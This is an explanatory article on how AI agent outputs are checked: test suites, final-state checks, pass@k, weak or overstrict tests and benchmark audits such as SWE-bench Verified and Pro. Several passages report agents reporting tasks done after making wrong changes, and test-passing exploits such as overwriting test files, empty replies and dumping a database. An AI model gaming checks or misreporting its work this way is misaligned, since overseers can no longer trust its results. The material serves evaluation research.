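# Measuring the value of AI agent outputs: code that runs, retrieval that succeeds and cited research answers

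## What a check measures and which tasks allow one

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as a terminal or a search engine. Agents repair software, look up facts and write research reports with citations, and the people who build or buy them want to know how good that work is. They rarely measure its value directly, because value appears late and takes a lot of work to observe. Instead they check something easier, such as whether the software passes its tests, whether the agent found the right item, or whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. How well a check indicates value depends on the task and on how often the check is wrong.

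Definitions of "agent" vary a little. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools to reach their goals. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) more concretely defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its context, runs the tools it calls and handles errors. Any score measures the model and harness together, so the same model can do better or worse in another harness.

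### Outcomes, proxies and checkers

An outcome is verifiable if a stated procedure can determine whether it is right or wrong, regardless of anyone's preferences. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a program can check.

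Even so clean an outcome is usually a proxy measure: a quantity that people measure because it is cheap, in place of the value they care about. In one benchmark task that Anthropic describes, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the task's designers had foreseen. The benchmark counted the attempt as a failure. (The airline might have agreed with the benchmark. Value is always value to somebody.)

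The checker, which gives the verdict, can be a program (such as a test suite or a comparison with an answer key), a person, or a language model with grading instructions, called an LLM judge. Programs are fast and give the same verdict every time, but Anthropic warns that they are brittle when a valid output takes an unexpected form. LLM judges can handle free text, though their verdicts can vary between runs and someone must calibrate them against human graders. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

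### From "it ran" to "it was worth having"

Suppose a company's invoicing program contains a date parser, code that turns text such as 03/04/2026 into a calendar date. The parser reads this as 4 March, but the company's European customers mean 3 April. Someone asks an agent to fix the parser, and the agent returns a patch, a proposed change to existing code.

The easiest check is whether the patched program runs, meaning that it takes the text and returns a date without crashing. That date may still be 4 March, so the company also runs its test suite, which compares the program's output for known dates with the expected results. The tests can miss the error if they only use dates like 25/12/2026, which can be read only one way because there is no 25th month. A patch that swaps day and month only when the first number exceeds 12 will pass all of these tests and still read 03/04/2026 as 4 March.

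A better suite would catch that. The patch then goes to a maintainer, who decides which patches enter the project and may reject code that gets every date right, perhaps because the project already has a function for regional date formats and the agent has written a second one. Even an accepted patch may have little value. If the European customers moved to electronic invoices with unambiguous dates last year, the patch will never be used on a real invoice. Or the maintainer may have spent an hour reviewing a fix that would have taken ten minutes to write by hand.

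Success at one step, then, doesn't guarantee success at the next. Later steps are also slower and more expensive to observe. Checking that code runs takes a few seconds, while finding out whether a change was valuable may take months, and measurement tends to stop early. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the two coding benchmarks that Anthropic singles out as widely used, measure only whether the tests pass.

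### Which tasks a checker can judge

Code with a clear specification is among the easiest outputs to judge. The checker needs an environment with the right language version, libraries and data, where it can run the patch and compare its behaviour with the specification. The environment also has to be clean. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage from version history left by earlier attempts. A lookup with one answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, needs only an answer key and a rule for deciding when two ways of writing the answer count as the same.

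A cited research answer can be checked only in part. A checker with access to the source can compare a sentence with the page it cites, and with a list of key facts it can see which ones the answer covers. These comparisons don't settle whether the report as a whole is thorough or has the right emphasis. Anthropic observes that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, that market scans and scientific reports have different standards, and that the reference pages keep changing.

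Advice, design and originality often can't be checked by running the output or comparing it with an answer key. Sometimes a true answer exists but arrives too late to be useful. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. In other cases the answer depends on who is asking, so a checker can do little more than collect people's opinions.

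Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses a similar sorting mathematically. Let X be the request and Y the output the requester wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about that output before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request removes. The ratio R = I(X;Y) / H(Y) is a ceiling on how reliably any model can do the task. Part of the shortfall, 1 − R, is resolvable with more information, as when the agent asks which customers write the day first in dates. The rest is subjective, and no information can remove it because the right output depends on taste or on the reader.

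Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when its resolvable and subjective components are both zero, as with arithmetic, formal proofs and completely specified code. Factual questions and ambiguous coding requests have only the resolvable component, while creative writing and open-ended advice have both. These classes depend on what the request determines, so a checker can sometimes fully grade a task that Majumdar doesn't call fully verifiable. For example, a factual question falls in the middle class because the request does not contain the answer, but a checker with the answer key can grade it completely.

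Benchmark scores fit the scheme reasonably well. Majumdar compared the best scores on benchmarks where leading models have similar scores, a sign that progress has stalled. The best scores were nearly perfect in mathematics, where exact checkers exist, but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This pattern could come from a limit set by taste or from noisy grading of the writing.

### What checking costs

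Checks are attractive because they can take far less effort than the work itself. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. For example, a finished sudoku grid can be checked in one pass, while solving it means trying many candidates against the constraints.

In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much more work web search agents do to find an answer than to verify one. They used BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to confirm. One question asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game featured in a famous record book, whose third inspired a later sequel and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent would have to search an enormous number of games to find the answer from these clues, but could check a given title by looking up its release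 year and a few facts about its series. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls on average to find an answer and 18 to verify one.

The gap between the calls needed to solve a question and to verify an answer shrinks as questions get easier. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, GLM-4.5 made an average of 17.4 calls to solve a question and 10.6 to verify an answer. Another model, K2, made 6.2 calls to solve and 5.8 to verify. All these figures measure effort, and a verifier can make 18 calls and still approve a wrong answer.

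Checking is easier partly because someone did work beforehand. Wei notes that checking the final answer to a competition math problem is trivial with the answer key at hand, and that test cases with ample coverage make checking code trivial too. Writing a careful key or set of tests takes effort, which is worthwhile when it will be used to check many attempts, as in a benchmark that hundreds of agents will take. A user with one question usually has no key and has to check the answer some other way.

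Other tasks are harder to check than to do, and writing code can be one of them. A test shows only how a program handles the tested inputs, but a secure program has to handle every input safely, including those an attacker will choose. Zeng and colleagues point out that code may be fairly straightforward to write, while showing that it has no vulnerabilities can require a full audit or formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. When the developers added one feature, updating the proof took around a person-year.

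Agents have since made proofs much less work to write. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified the 6,657-line operating-system kernel xv6 in 102 days, with AI agents helping to write the proofs. The proofs run to about 1.6 million lines, but nobody has to inspect them because a proof-checking program validates them. The theorem does not cover whether one process can leak data to another, and preventing such leaks is a good part of what most people mean by "secure".

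A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify a collection of security software. He estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand, based on a single comparison with one junior developer. In the code for SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the session keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order. The error surfaced when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with existing SSH software. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), generative AI has changed how much work it takes to produce candidate proofs, but has not by itself changed how much work it takes to trust them. Someone still has to decide what "secure" means for a given program and confirm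 that the formal statement matches.

### The four outcomes of a check

An output is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Take 100 patches for the date parser, 60 of them right, and a checker that makes both kinds of error (the numbers are invented):

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is right** | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) |
| **Patch is wrong** | 4 (false positives) | 36 (true negatives) |

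The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, here 4 of 40, or 10 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 12 of 60, or 20 percent. Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs are right, and that takes a better and usually more expensive checker, such as expert review.

The chance that an accepted patch is wrong depends on both rates and on the share of all patches that are right. In the table, it is 4 in 52, or about 8 percent. If only 10 of the 100 patches were right, the same checker would accept 8 right patches and 9 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted patches would be wrong.

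The pass rate is the share of attempts that the checker accepts, and both kinds of error affect it. If r is the share of right outputs, the pass rate equals r × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − r) × false-positive rate. For the patches in the table, the pass rate is 52 percent, although 60 percent of them are right. If only a third were right, the errors would cancel and the pass rate would be exactly a third, but one in five accepted patches would still be wrong.

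Errors of this kind can badly distort a measurement. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. According to Anthropic, the grading penalised an answer of 96.12 where the key had 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and other tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95 percent after the benchmark was repaired and the harness was replaced with a less restrictive one.

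A correct verdict can also mislead about an agent's ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is to change nothing. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks. The paper distinguishes outcome validity, whether a pass means that the agent succeeded at the task, from task validity, whether success at the task means that the agent has the ability being tested. The empty agent's passes are a failure of task validity, which the four cells of the table do not show.

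Writing a good checker is hard because it must accept every valid solution and reject everything else, whereas solving the task takes only one valid solution. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 agent tasks and ran the checkers on 4,993 outputs whose correctness they had established separately. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of the right outputs and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of the wrong ones. The rejection rates for wrong outputs are high partly because some checkers rejected every output for their task. Such checkers produced about nine in ten of the false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed more closely. On one banking task, a checker written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless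 query. The model's own trial runs had left out the same query, so they could not reveal the mistake.

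## Checking code by running it

Checks on code range from testing whether the text is valid code to testing whether a program has left a database in the right state. Stronger checks catch errors that weaker ones miss, but they take more preparation. Any computer with Python installed can detect a missing bracket, while checking that a program handled a refund correctly requires a copy of the shop's database and a decision about what it should contain afterwards.

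### From valid syntax to hidden tests

The weakest check is whether the code parses, meaning it follows the language's grammar. This check catches a missing bracket but not a call to a function that doesn't exist, because Python looks up names only when it reaches the line that uses them. Running the code catches the bad call if the run reaches that line.

Code can pass both checks and still be wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an example from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They asked for a function of four numbers that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from x and from w, and multiplies the four results. Codex wrote this, without the comments:

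```python
def do_work(x, y, z, w):
    t = y + 3   # correct, but the function never uses t
    u = x - 4   # the same problem with u
    v = z * w   # w should be 4 smaller
    return v
```

The function runs without error on any four numbers. Comparing its output with a known answer is the first check that catches the mistake. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the right result is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the function returns 12. As with the date parser, the choice of input matters, because when z = 0 the right answer and the function's answer are both zero.

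A program can also match a known answer without doing the task, for instance by always returning 16. Benchmarks therefore use several tests and keep them hidden until the model has submitted its code. HumanEval, the benchmark introduced with Codex, has 164 short problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

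Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. This works badly because there are many ways to write the same program. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Running the code avoids this problem but is riskier, because nobody knows in advance what a generated program will do. Chen and colleagues ran each program in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the host computer and the network. Tests usually have a time limit. On a set of competition problems called APPS, some Codex programs gave no wrong answer but took more than three seconds on at least one test, which counts as a failure.

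Codex passed 28.8 percent of HumanEval's problems on a single attempt. HumanEval is now obsolete as a test of leading models, but *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in several languages, still follows HumanEval's scoring method.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's problems take a few lines to solve, whereas working programmers mostly change existing code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from such changes. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Maintainers had merged each of these, and each resolved a reported issue and included tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. Each pull request's code became the reference solution, and its tests became the checker.

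One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that HuberRegressor, a tool for fitting a line to data with outliers, crashed when given true/false values. The user expected it to convert them to numbers, as a similar tool in the library does. The model receives the user's report and the repository as it stood before the fix. It doesn't receive the human patch, the new tests, or the list of existing tests that count towards the grade (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

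Claude 2, which Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, wrote a small function that converts true/false values to numbers and called it before fitting the line. (It got the relevant file and wrote the patch in one go. A current agent has to find the file itself, and can run code before it submits.) The grading then goes as follows:

1. The grading program restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it with the right versions of Python and other libraries.
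2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch has formatting errors, the program tries to repair them, and if the patch still doesn't apply, the score is zero.
4. It runs the test files that the original pull request changed.
5. It compares the results with two lists. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed both times.

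The scikit-learn task has one fail-to-pass test, which fits the tool to true/false values, and nine pass-to-pass tests, which cover cases such as weighted samples and sparse data. Claude 2's patch passed all ten, so the task counted as resolved. The human fix was simpler. It added an argument to an existing call to a validation function.

The pass-to-pass tests matter because a patch can fix one thing and break another. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, a user complained that the program recognised commands in a certain type of data file only when they were in capitals. Claude 2 changed the search pattern from capitals to lower case, so it no longer matched commands in capitals. The patch failed the new test and some of the old ones. The human fix made the program ignore case.

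Jimenez and colleagues also tried to remove tasks that nobody could pass fairly. They excluded tasks whose tests call a function that first appeared in the human patch, because a model would have to guess the function's name.

Claude 2 resolved 1.96 percent of SWE-bench when a search program chose the files it worked from. Most scores reported now are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The top scores are close to the maximum. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June. The tasks are also fairly small. According to Brand and Denain, the annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could do about nine in ten of them within an hour, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

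SWE-bench Pro is harder, and both Claude models score about 80 percent on it. Auditors have found faulty tests in both benchmarks. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys newer benchmarks that cover other programming languages, collect fresh issues continuously to limit contamination, or ask for new features and faster code instead of bug fixes. When the task is to make code faster, the code must pass the tests, and the benchmark also measures the speed-up. Stricter standards can lower scores a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scores only 29.3 percent on FrontierCode, which requires code to meet production standards.

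### Checking the state an agent leaves behind

An agent that processes a refund or books a flight changes a database. A final-state check reads the database or files after the agent has stopped and compares them with what they should contain.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this check for customer service, with a language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look up other records and hold the conversation in any order.

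Comparing the database with a single goal state works only if the task has a single right outcome. If the instructions leave the payment method open, for example, the simulated customer may choose differently each time. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved for such ambiguities. Some errors remained. Other researchers have since corrected the retail and airline tasks, and *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses their versions. τ-bench also has two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench.

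The final state doesn't record how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies final-state checks to 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. To pass a task, the agent must satisfy all of that task's checks, which accept different routes to the right result but reject missing, wrong or extra changes. In an average of 10 percent of the failed runs, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, such as an update to the wrong record. Sometimes it then reported that the job was done. A checker that only tested whether the agent's commands ran without error would have accepted these runs.

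### Credit for some of the tests

SWE-bench gives a patch one point if it passes every listed test and zero otherwise. Jiang and colleagues found that 76.4 percent of the 242 papers in their survey report this all-or-nothing score.

An alternative to a binary score is to give credit for the fraction of tests passed. This is useful when models solve very few tasks completely, because scores of zero don't show which model came closest. The APPS paper reported the fraction for roughly this reason, though Chen and colleagues chose not to use it on the same problems. *CodeForge-MA* notes that the binary score is also hard to interpret early in training, so it tracks a smoother measure of similarity to reference code too. However, it never uses that measure to choose between models.

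On SWE-bench, giving partial credit for the share of tests passed would be badly misleading. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. On such a task, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of 52 tests, or 98 percent. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks two of the pass-to-pass tests passes only 50, so it scores lower than the agent that did nothing.

This isn't a rare case. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that applied successfully when the model was given the right files:

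| | All pass-to-pass tests pass | At least one pass-to-pass test fails |
|---|---|---|
| **All fail-to-pass tests pass** | 110 (resolved) | 26 |
| **Some fail-to-pass tests pass** | 15 | 20 |
| **No fail-to-pass test passes** | 471 | 436 |

The largest group, 471 patches, had no effect that the tests could detect, yet most of these would score well on the fraction of tests passed. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests would fix that, but it would give full marks to the 26 patches that fixed the issue and broke something else. The fraction also treats all tests as equally important, even though ten tests may cover variations of one minor feature while a single test covers the login.

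Partial credit makes more sense when parts of the output are useful on their own. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades documents, spreadsheets and presentations from 100 office tasks that take people 2.32 hours on average. Programs inspect the finished files, award points for each requirement met and deduct points for unintended damage, since the user would have to repair it. The deductions prevent an agent from collecting points for the easy requirements while ruining the rest of the file. The best model scored 17.91 and human workers scored 27.79, so the scale is evidently strict.

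Code can also be judged by whether a client would pay for it. In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, Noever and McKee (2025) gave models synthetic programming tasks based on freelance job adverts, each with an estimated price. A model "earned" the price only if its code passed every test, because clients often don't pay for partial work unless the contract has milestones. To separate near misses from complete failures, they also reported the share of tests passed, which seems sensible.

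### Repeated attempts

Agents' outputs vary from run to run, so the same agent can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Suppose it attempts a task n times and c of the runs pass. The simplest summary is the pass rate, c/n. Two other figures describe what happens over k runs, where k is at most n:

- The chance of **at least one success in k runs**, written pass@k, is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).
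- The chance of **success in all k runs**, written pass^k, is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator in both formulas counts all the ways to pick k of the n runs. In the first, C(n−c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, and subtracting their share from 1 gives the share with at least one success. In the second, C(c, k) counts the picks that contain only successes. A benchmark averages the results over all its tasks.

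With 10 runs, 3 of them successful, and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Of these, 21 contain two failures and 3 contain two successes. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 0.53, and the chance of two successes is 3/45, or 0.07. With k = 1, both formulas give 0.3.

Estimates calculated directly from the success rate of 0.3 are biased. For the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds, this method gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which Chen and colleagues show is a biased estimate. It is too low because the calculation in effect allows the same run to be drawn twice. For the chance that both runs succeed, the method gives 0.3² = 0.09, which is too high and makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

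Pass@k suits users who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. A developer with a thorough test suite can ask for 100 patches and keep one that passes. Without such tests, pass@k overstates how often a user will end up with a working program. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5 percent when they used the hidden tests to choose a program, and 44.5 percent when they used the model's own probabilities. Even a few examples can help users choose. On introductory APPS problems, the chance that one submission would pass rose from 4.14 to 22.78 percent when the researchers generated 1,000 programs and considered only those that passed the three examples in the problem statement.

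Pass^k is for users who depend on every run. Yao and colleagues proposed it for customer service, where a company may get the same request thousands of times and each customer sees only one attempt. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of their retail tasks on a single run, but only about 25 percent in all eight runs. Current models still show a gap, and its size varies a lot. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50 percent of single runs and solved 47.53 percent of tasks in all 20. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.37 and 17.60 percent. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35 percent of tasks at least once, but only 10.93 percent in all 20 runs.

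If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03 percent of them. It actually did so on 47.53 percent, which means that it solves nearly half of the tasks reliably and its failures are concentrated in the rest. A company could make use of this reliability if it can tell in advance which tasks the agent will solve.

Consistent results are useful only if they are also correct. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2 percent of one group of tasks at least once in three runs and 31.2 percent in all three. It solved none of the tasks in another group in any run, so its results there were perfectly consistent but always wrong.

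The single-run success rate is the relevant figure for someone who will run the agent once and look at the result, and it is the one coding benchmarks usually publish. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that SWE-bench and its variants evaluate one attempt per issue, so their scores can't show whether an agent would resolve the same issues again. A model's best single-run and many-run rates may also require different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. One Codex model did best on a single attempt at a temperature of 0.2 and over 100 attempts at 0.8. The higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds but makes each attempt less reliable.

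Repetition also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 2 percent of right outputs at random, an agent that is always right will pass 20 runs in a row only 67 percent of the time. If it wrongly accepts 2 percent of wrong outputs, an agent that is always wrong has a 33 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because comparing two database states requires no judgement. The comparison gives consistent verdicts, but an error in the goal state will affect all 20 runs.

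## How tests accept wrong code and reject right code

A test suite accepts a wrong patch when no test covers the case the patch gets wrong. It rejects a right patch when a test requires something the task didn't specify. Both errors are common in SWE-bench and its successors, largely because these benchmarks judge hundreds of other solutions with tests that a developer wrote to confirm one particular change. The developer had no reason to consider every other way of solving the problem.

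### Catching wrong patches with more tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests to SWE-bench to find wrong patches. For each task, GPT-4o read the issue and the existing tests, chose where to add a new test and wrote it. The researchers ran the new test on two copies of the project, one with the human fix and one with an agent's patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

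In one task from seaborn, a charting library, a function that fits a curve to x and y values had to handle missing data. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test, in which both x and y had missing values, but failed a new test in which only x did.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had passed those tasks with 584 patches, 92 of which were wrong. Other errors came from the program that reads the log after each run to determine which tests passed. It often misread entries that ran over two lines. Repairing it changed which tests counted in 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the corrections lowered the top agent's score only from 55.0 to 53.6 percent.

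Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder:

1. A language model reads the issue, the human fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any test that depends on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.
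3. The model writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests. Three language-model judgements decide, by majority, whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the human fix.
4. When a wrong patch still passes, the model writes a test that rejects it. When a patch equivalent to the human fix fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because a test can run a line of code without noticing that the result is wrong.

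Django's admin pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Copying creates a record, so the button should appear for users who have permission to add records. In one Django task, an agent's patch also required permission to change records. The patch passed because the original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Most of the drop in the average score came from step 1, which only asked for more tests and lowered the average by 10.34 points. Covering the unrun lines brought the total drop to 11.30 points, and using the deliberately wrong patches brought it to 14.56.

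Some of the new tests were wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which a new test required something specific to the human fix. In one, the task was to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displayed binary data, but a new test also required the display to be at most 42 characters long because the human fix used that limit. The researchers corrected such tests before the final count. Excluding all 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15 percent.

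Deciding what counts as wrong is harder. In the paper's leading example, the task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The human fix converts the password to a string. Twenty-five agent patches don't, and a new test with an integer password rejects them. But the paper's summary of the task doesn't mention integer passwords, so someone could reasonably count these patches as right.

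*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to settle such cases by deriving each new test from the task's text. An agent looks for a requirement that a passing patch may violate and writes a test for that requirement. The human fix must pass the test and the patch must fail it. A second agent, which judges by the text alone, discards tests that require more than the text does. One task requires code that can assign values to a list in reverse order. An agent's patch worked when the values came from a separate list, as in the official tests, but failed when the program assigned a list to its own reverse, because the patch overwrote values it still had to read.

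TestJack found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, or 34.4 percent, violated a requirement. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate across all attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 percent. Three of the benchmarks were built specifically to avoid weak tests. The exact share is less certain than the examples because a language model makes the final judgment about what the text requires.

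Earlier studies found a smaller share of wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis that found 12.75 percent for an agent using GPT-4, and another study that found an average of 7.8 percent across three systems. The agents and benchmarks differ, but a more thorough search probably also finds more errors. It also finds more differences that nobody can classify. According to TestJack, an earlier method that compared patches with the human fix could confirm errors in only 28.6 percent of the differing patches it reviewed, and most could not be judged either way.

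### Passing without doing the task

Zhu and colleagues studied ten benchmarks and found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks. Seven of the benchmarks had checks that could score an outcome wrongly, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes questions with no answer, and its LLM judge accepts an empty reply to them. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent can pass by copying the entire database into its reply, because the check only requires the right text to appear somewhere in the reply. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, randomized the numbers in its inputs but didn't vary the data's shape or memory layout. This inflated the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, which uses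 paid freelance tasks, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent.

Benchmark developers can find some of these faults with little effort before release. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and the reference solution should pass every task. Neither check would have exposed the seaborn patch, which did most of what the task required.

A test that works when it is written can stop working later. The OSWorld benchmark tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its browser tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 such tasks had stopped working because the sites had changed. As a result, one agent's score on this part of the benchmark was 28 points too low.

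### Right patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to have fair tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that had no major problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that faulty tests still caused many of the remaining failures on the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 82 of the audited tasks (59.4 percent), or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

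The 16 percent figure is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Overly strict tests are probably rarer in those tasks, since o3 usually passed them. Weak tests may well be more common there, and auditing failures is a poor way to find them.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these tasks concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show type annotations. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before the first test can run. SWE-bench's creators had tried to exclude tasks like this.

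In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked functionality missing from the description. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with one function, but the task describes only the last of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

A model can pass tests that require details missing from the task description if the fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes the point that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

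OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a Django task about usernames, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. Contamination is a problem with task validity, not an error by the checker. The tests are correct to accept a right fix that a model recalls, but the pass no longer shows that the model can repair unfamiliar software.

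Contamination and strict tests make each other worse, since a model that remembers the function's name passes where a model that works from the issue fails. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent, which means it failed only about 22 tasks and passed at least 59 or so of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed. The score doesn't show whether the model remembered the hidden details, whether it guessed them from the project's conventions, or whether the auditors underestimated what a model could work out.

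### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several languages and require larger changes. People added a list of requirements to each issue so that agents would not have to guess what the tests expected.

The day after the recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *swe bench pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. Its most common finding was that tests barely checked the required functionality. In one task, though, the tests reject a correct patch. The project flipt had implemented the condition "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", and the tests contain the same mistake. They require the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159, 4" to evaluate as false.

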